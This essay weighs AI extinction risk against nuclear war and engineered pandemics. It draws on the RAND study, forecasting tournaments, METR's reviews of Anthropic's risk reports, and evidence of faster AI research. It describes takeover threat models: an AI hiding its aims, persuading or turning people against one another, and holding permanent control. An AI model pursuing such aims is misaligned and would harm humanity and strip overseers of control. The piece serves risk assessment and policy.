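In May 2025 the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation known for its work on nuclear strategy, published a study of whether AI could cause human extinction. Michael Vermeer, the physical scientist who led it, explains the reasoning in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. He and his colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, tried to disprove their own sceptical hypothesis, which was that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is "conclusively an extinction threat", because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered.

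They did not ask whether an AI would want to kill everyone, only whether it could succeed, and they did not count any disaster that left survivors. They considered three ways an AI might try:

- Nuclear war would probably leave some people alive, even if an AI somehow launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads.
- A pandemic was a plausible extinction threat, but some communities would isolate themselves, and an AI would have to reach them too. A few thousand survivors might be enough to revive the species.
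- Ordinary climate change would not kill everyone, since people could move as far as the poles. The researchers could not rule out far more extreme warming that an AI brought about on purpose.

Vermeer's team concludes that extinction by AI would be very hard to bring about but not impossible, and that it could not happen by accident in any of these ways. The team thinks that to cause extinction, an AI would need four capabilities: to have extinction as its objective, to gain control of the physical systems that could cause it, to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing, and to keep going without human support once society had begun to collapse. They also think someone could plausibly create an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally.

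An outcome that requires four conditions is not necessarily very unlikely, because meeting one condition can make the others more likely. An AI able to take over factories and weapons, for example, would probably be good at persuasion as well. If the conditions were independent and each had a 10 per cent chance, the chance of all four would be 1 in 10,000. But if the objective had a 10 per cent chance, and each further condition had an 80 per cent chance once the earlier ones held, the chance of all four would be about 5 per cent. These numbers are only examples, and Vermeer gives none of his own.

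The study is also weaker evidence of safety than its hypothesis might suggest. Because the hypothesis includes the word "conclusively", a plausible but unproven scenario does not refute it. A team's failure to think of a way to kill everyone also doesn't show that there isn't one. A similar team studying nuclear war in 1960 would probably have missed nuclear winter.

Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* argues that the study pays too little attention to what an AI could do after taking control of society. Such an AI would not have to kill everyone in a single attack before anyone could react. It could turn some people against others, as governments have done in genocides. If people could never regain control, it would have almost unlimited time.

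If an AI had that much power, RAND's other obstacles would look small. But this criticism depends on an AI gaining control over billions of people who did not want it to, which is the hardest step to imagine. RAND had made control of the key physical systems one of its four conditions. The two sides disagree mainly about whether there will be an all-powerful AI, and less about what it could do.

RAND's strict definition of extinction also leaves out part of what Ord and others fear. If an AI permanently took control and left people with no say over their future, that would be an existential catastrophe even if nobody died, no matter how many people lived on remote islands.

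Vermeer does not think the possibility of extinction is a reason to stop developing AI, because people value its benefits and the danger is so uncertain. He recommends research on AI safety, fewer nuclear weapons, limits on the most powerful greenhouse gases and better pandemic surveillance. The last three would also protect people from human enemies and accidents, so their value does not depend on who is right about AI.

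### Is there anything to compare AI with?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to all numerical estimates of the probability of extinction by AI. An insurer can estimate how likely a driver is to crash because it has records of thousands of similar drivers. Those drivers are a reference class, a group of past cases that provides a base rate. Extinction by AI has no reference class because nothing like it has happened.

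A risk can sometimes be estimated without a base rate. Astronomers can calculate whether a particular asteroid will hit the Earth because they know its orbit and the laws of motion. Physicists similarly had a theory of nuclear reactions when they asked whether the first bomb would ignite the air. No comparably good theory predicts how an AI more capable than people would behave. Estimates of the risk from AI therefore depend on personal judgement, which forecasters have mostly demonstrated on elections, wars and other events common enough to check.

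People who argue about AI tend to compare it to something in the past, and their conclusions depend on which comparison they choose. If they compare it to electricity or the internet, AI looks likely to cause accidents and upheaval but not extinction. It looks much more dangerous if they compare it to the arrival of modern humans in Neanderthal Europe. Neither comparison is close, because electricity cannot make plans and AI systems did not evolve to compete for food and territory.

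The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) describes three views of AI in the policy debate. On the "mirage" view, people exaggerate what AI can do, and the main dangers are fraud, wasted money and careless use. On the "normal technology" view, which Narayanan and Kapoor have defended, AI is powerful but manageable. On the "autonomous power" view, AI systems may become far more powerful than people and escape human control. The Federation advises policymakers to ask which historical reference classes a proposal relies on, including unstated ones.

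Other general arguments cannot show whether AI is the largest threat either. MacAskill's prior is about how influential our time is, not how dangerous it is. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, but nobody can count the black balls, which represent technologies that by default destroy the civilization that invents them.

Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a figure such as 3 per cent looks more exact than it is. But without a reference class, there is no basis for being sure that the chance is below 1 in a million either. Governments also have to divide money and attention between AI, diseases and nuclear weapons, so they need some view of which danger is larger. Rough figures at least show where people disagree.

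### Which threat comes first?

The table compares Ord's 2020 estimates with the median answers from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Ord estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years. The tournament's questions covered events by 2100 and defined human extinction as fewer than 5,000 people left.

| Outcome and source | AI | Engineered diseases | Nuclear war |
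|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe, Ord | 10% | 3% | 0.1% |
| Extinction, specialists | 3% | 1% | 0.55% |
| Extinction, superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.01% | 0.07% |
| A tenth of humanity dies, specialists | 12% | 3% | 8% |
| A tenth of humanity dies, superforecasters | 2.1% | 0.8% | 4% |

The superforecasters and the specialists both rank AI as the most likely cause of human extinction, and Ord's estimates also put it first for existential catastrophe. But the superforecasters think nuclear war is nearly twice as likely as AI to cause the deaths of a tenth of humanity, about 800 million people today. The specialists still rank AI first for this, by a smaller margin than for extinction.

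The order changes because the forecasters think a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity is more likely to go on to kill everyone if it is caused by AI than by nuclear war. A nuclear war would end when the warheads ran out, but an AI that had defeated humanity might keep killing. Dividing each group's figure for extinction by its figure for the death of a tenth of humanity gives a chance of very roughly 2 per cent for nuclear war among the superforecasters and 7 per cent among the specialists. For AI, it gives about 18 and 25 per cent.

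Nuclear war would probably rank higher as a cause of a collapse from which people recover than as a cause of extinction, because a large war could end modern societies without killing everyone. A permanent AI takeover might leave power stations and factories running, in which case it would count towards Ord's 10 per cent but not as a collapse or as extinction. These definitions explain part of the difference between Ord's estimates and the tournament's, but they can hardly explain why his figure for AI is 100 times his figure for nuclear war, when the ratio for both tournament groups is about 5.

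The threat most likely to kill a tenth of humanity may also differ between this decade and the whole century. The median specialist put the chance that AI would kill that many people at 0.35 per cent by 2030, 5 per cent by 2050 and 12 per cent by 2100. The superforecasters' figures were 0.01, 0.73 and 2.1 per cent. Nuclear war is a state risk, so it is reasonable to spread its probability evenly over the years. That gives about 0.9 per cent by 2030 for the specialists and 0.4 per cent for the superforecasters, both higher than either group's figure for AI by that date.

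### Why the forecasters disagree

The two groups disagreed even after extensive discussion. As Clancy describes the tournament, participants first made their own forecasts, then debated them in teams of specialists or of superforecasters. The organisers then merged the teams so that each included both groups, and finally showed everyone what the other teams had said. Participants could change their answers at every stage, and typically spent dozens of hours on the task. At the end, the specialists' estimate of the chance of extinction by AI was still eight times the superforecasters'.

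The forecasters disagreed more about worse outcomes. For biological dangers, their estimates of the yearly risk of extinction differed by a factor of 140, but Clancy estimates that their expected yearly death rates differed by a factor of only 20. The forecasters could use past pandemics to judge how often diseases kill many people, but they had no such cases for extinction, where Narayanan and Kapoor's objection applies most strongly.

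Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored both groups on 38 questions that had answers by mid-2025. The two groups did equally well overall, and much better than educated members of the public, so the scores give no reason to prefer either group's estimates of extinction risk. Both groups underestimated progress in AI and overestimated progress in climate technology.

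That is unsurprising, since the tournament ended in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. More recent statements are harder to put in a table. Vermeer, writing in 2025, says that forecasters often give AI a 0 to 10 per cent chance of causing extinction by 2100, a range that includes every AI estimate in the extinction rows above. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its own models, meaning that a model acts on aims its developers did not intend, as "very low" in February 2026 and "low" in August. The change shows that the company thinks the risk is rising, but nobody can tell from the word "low" whether it is higher or lower than the risk of nuclear war.

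The columns also overlap. If a terrorist used an AI system to design a disease, the deaths could count under AI or engineered diseases. Clancy cites a 2023 paper by Soice and colleagues suggesting that language models could tutor people trying to make biological weapons, though critics said the paper should have compared the models with an ordinary search engine. Anthropic runs filters to stop its models from giving such help. The Next Web reports that these filters were not running on conversations with Anthropic's contractors for about eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026.

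Ranking AI against other threats as if they were separate leaves out the ways AI could raise or lower those other risks. The Federation of American Scientists treats risk as threat × vulnerability × consequence, and thinks AI may increase all three. It may give attackers new abilities, add systems that people do not fully understand, and leave less time to respond. If AI raised each factor by half, the risk from a given danger would be about 3.4 times as high. AI could also lower other risks. Clancy raises the possibility that advanced AI will lead to technologies that remove the threat of biological weapons altogether.

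### Low risk now

None of these rankings shows when the danger will begin. In October 2026 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's conclusion that the risk from its models was low as of July (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or to the training meant to give the models good aims, and called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

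This review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review, though it did neither. They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there was one.

The reason given for the low risk rating matters more for the future than the rating itself. Suppose there is a 1 in 10 chance that a model has dangerous aims, a 1 in 2 chance that the safeguards would fail to stop it, and a 1 in 10,000 chance that it could cause a catastrophe if they failed. The risk is 1 in 200,000. If later models have a 1 in 10 chance of being able to cause a catastrophe, and nothing else changes, the risk rises to 1 in 200. Similarly, humanity was safe from extinction by nuclear weapons in 1946 because there were so few of them.

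Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that relevant capabilities might change suddenly as models grow. A low rating for July 2026 therefore suggests that the danger had probably not begun by then, but it is very weak evidence about 2028. According to *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, the rating was still "low" for Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November. Mowshowitz tentatively agrees with that rating.

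### Faster progress than people expected

How soon the danger arrives depends on how fast AI improves, which most forecasters have underestimated. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. AI experts underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies slightly overestimated it. Todd found that a forecaster could have done well by taking what company leaders predicted for the next six months and expecting it in six to eighteen months.

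| Forecast | What people expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd, more optimistic than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd, well above average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, in human working time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
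| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The largest forecasting error was about mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve a major open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, and their median estimate was about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. He had given only a 7 per cent chance of this happening by the end of 2027.

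AI progress slowed only temporarily, though some commentators thought it was ending. In 2025, Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them?* found no sign in the latest language models of the exponential improvement of 2022 and 2023. Someone who expected the danger to come later because of that view would have been relying on a temporary slowdown.

Todd's record is a good reason to think the danger could start sooner, but a weaker reason to think extinction is more likely. A mathematics test does not measure whether an AI has harmful aims or could run factories without people. Forecasters were also right that AI would have no large effect on GDP or employment by now, so its abilities have grown faster than its effects on the world. But some superforecasters may have given extinction by AI a low probability because they did not expect very capable systems until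 late in the century, and if so, they now have a reason to raise it.

METR has since found that progress at Anthropic itself has sped up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out on 5 November, after an investigation of about eleven weeks. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that since October 2025 the models' combined score on a range of tests had grown about 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, was not the cause. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI helping with research, and saw no significant bottleneck that would stop further progress.

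If AI would have become dangerous to everyone after ten more years of progress at the old pace, it would become so after just over five years at 1.9 times that pace. If the pace doubled every year from there, it would take about two and a half years. The ten years is only an example, because nobody knows how much more progress it would take.

There are reasons for caution about METR's finding. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, saying it could help competitors, and METR thought that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. In informal polls and interviews, Anthropic's staff estimated that its best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, far more than the pace of progress increased. They may have overestimated, or much of the work AI speeds up may not limit progress.

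According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, another of Mowshowitz's posts, METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, which makes the finding harder to dismiss as a product of their expectations. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. In Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, he says the rate of acceleration determines how quickly the risks increase. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the whole industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up.

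### Would anyone notice in time?

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on the same day as the assessment, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. The review appeared nearly four months after the date it covers, and Anthropic had meanwhile finished training two newer models. At 1.9 times the old pace, four months bring as much progress as more than seven months used to.

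The Federation of American Scientists advises policymakers to ask whether evidence of a danger is likely to arrive before it is too late to change course. Timely evidence was usually likely with nuclear arsenals, since building thousands of warheads took years and other countries could watch the tests. It may not be likely with AI, because companies use their most capable models privately before releasing them, and outsiders get only partial information, late.

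People who expect the danger to begin suddenly therefore want governments to act before there is proof. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes that countries halt dangerous advances in AI while keeping today's safe uses, until development can resume without such risks. Vermeer would rather continue development for its benefits and invest in safety. Governments could follow Vermeer's advice for now and still stop later if dangerous capabilities arrive gradually and outsiders can measure them. If those capabilities arrive between one review and the next, governments may not get a later chance to stop.
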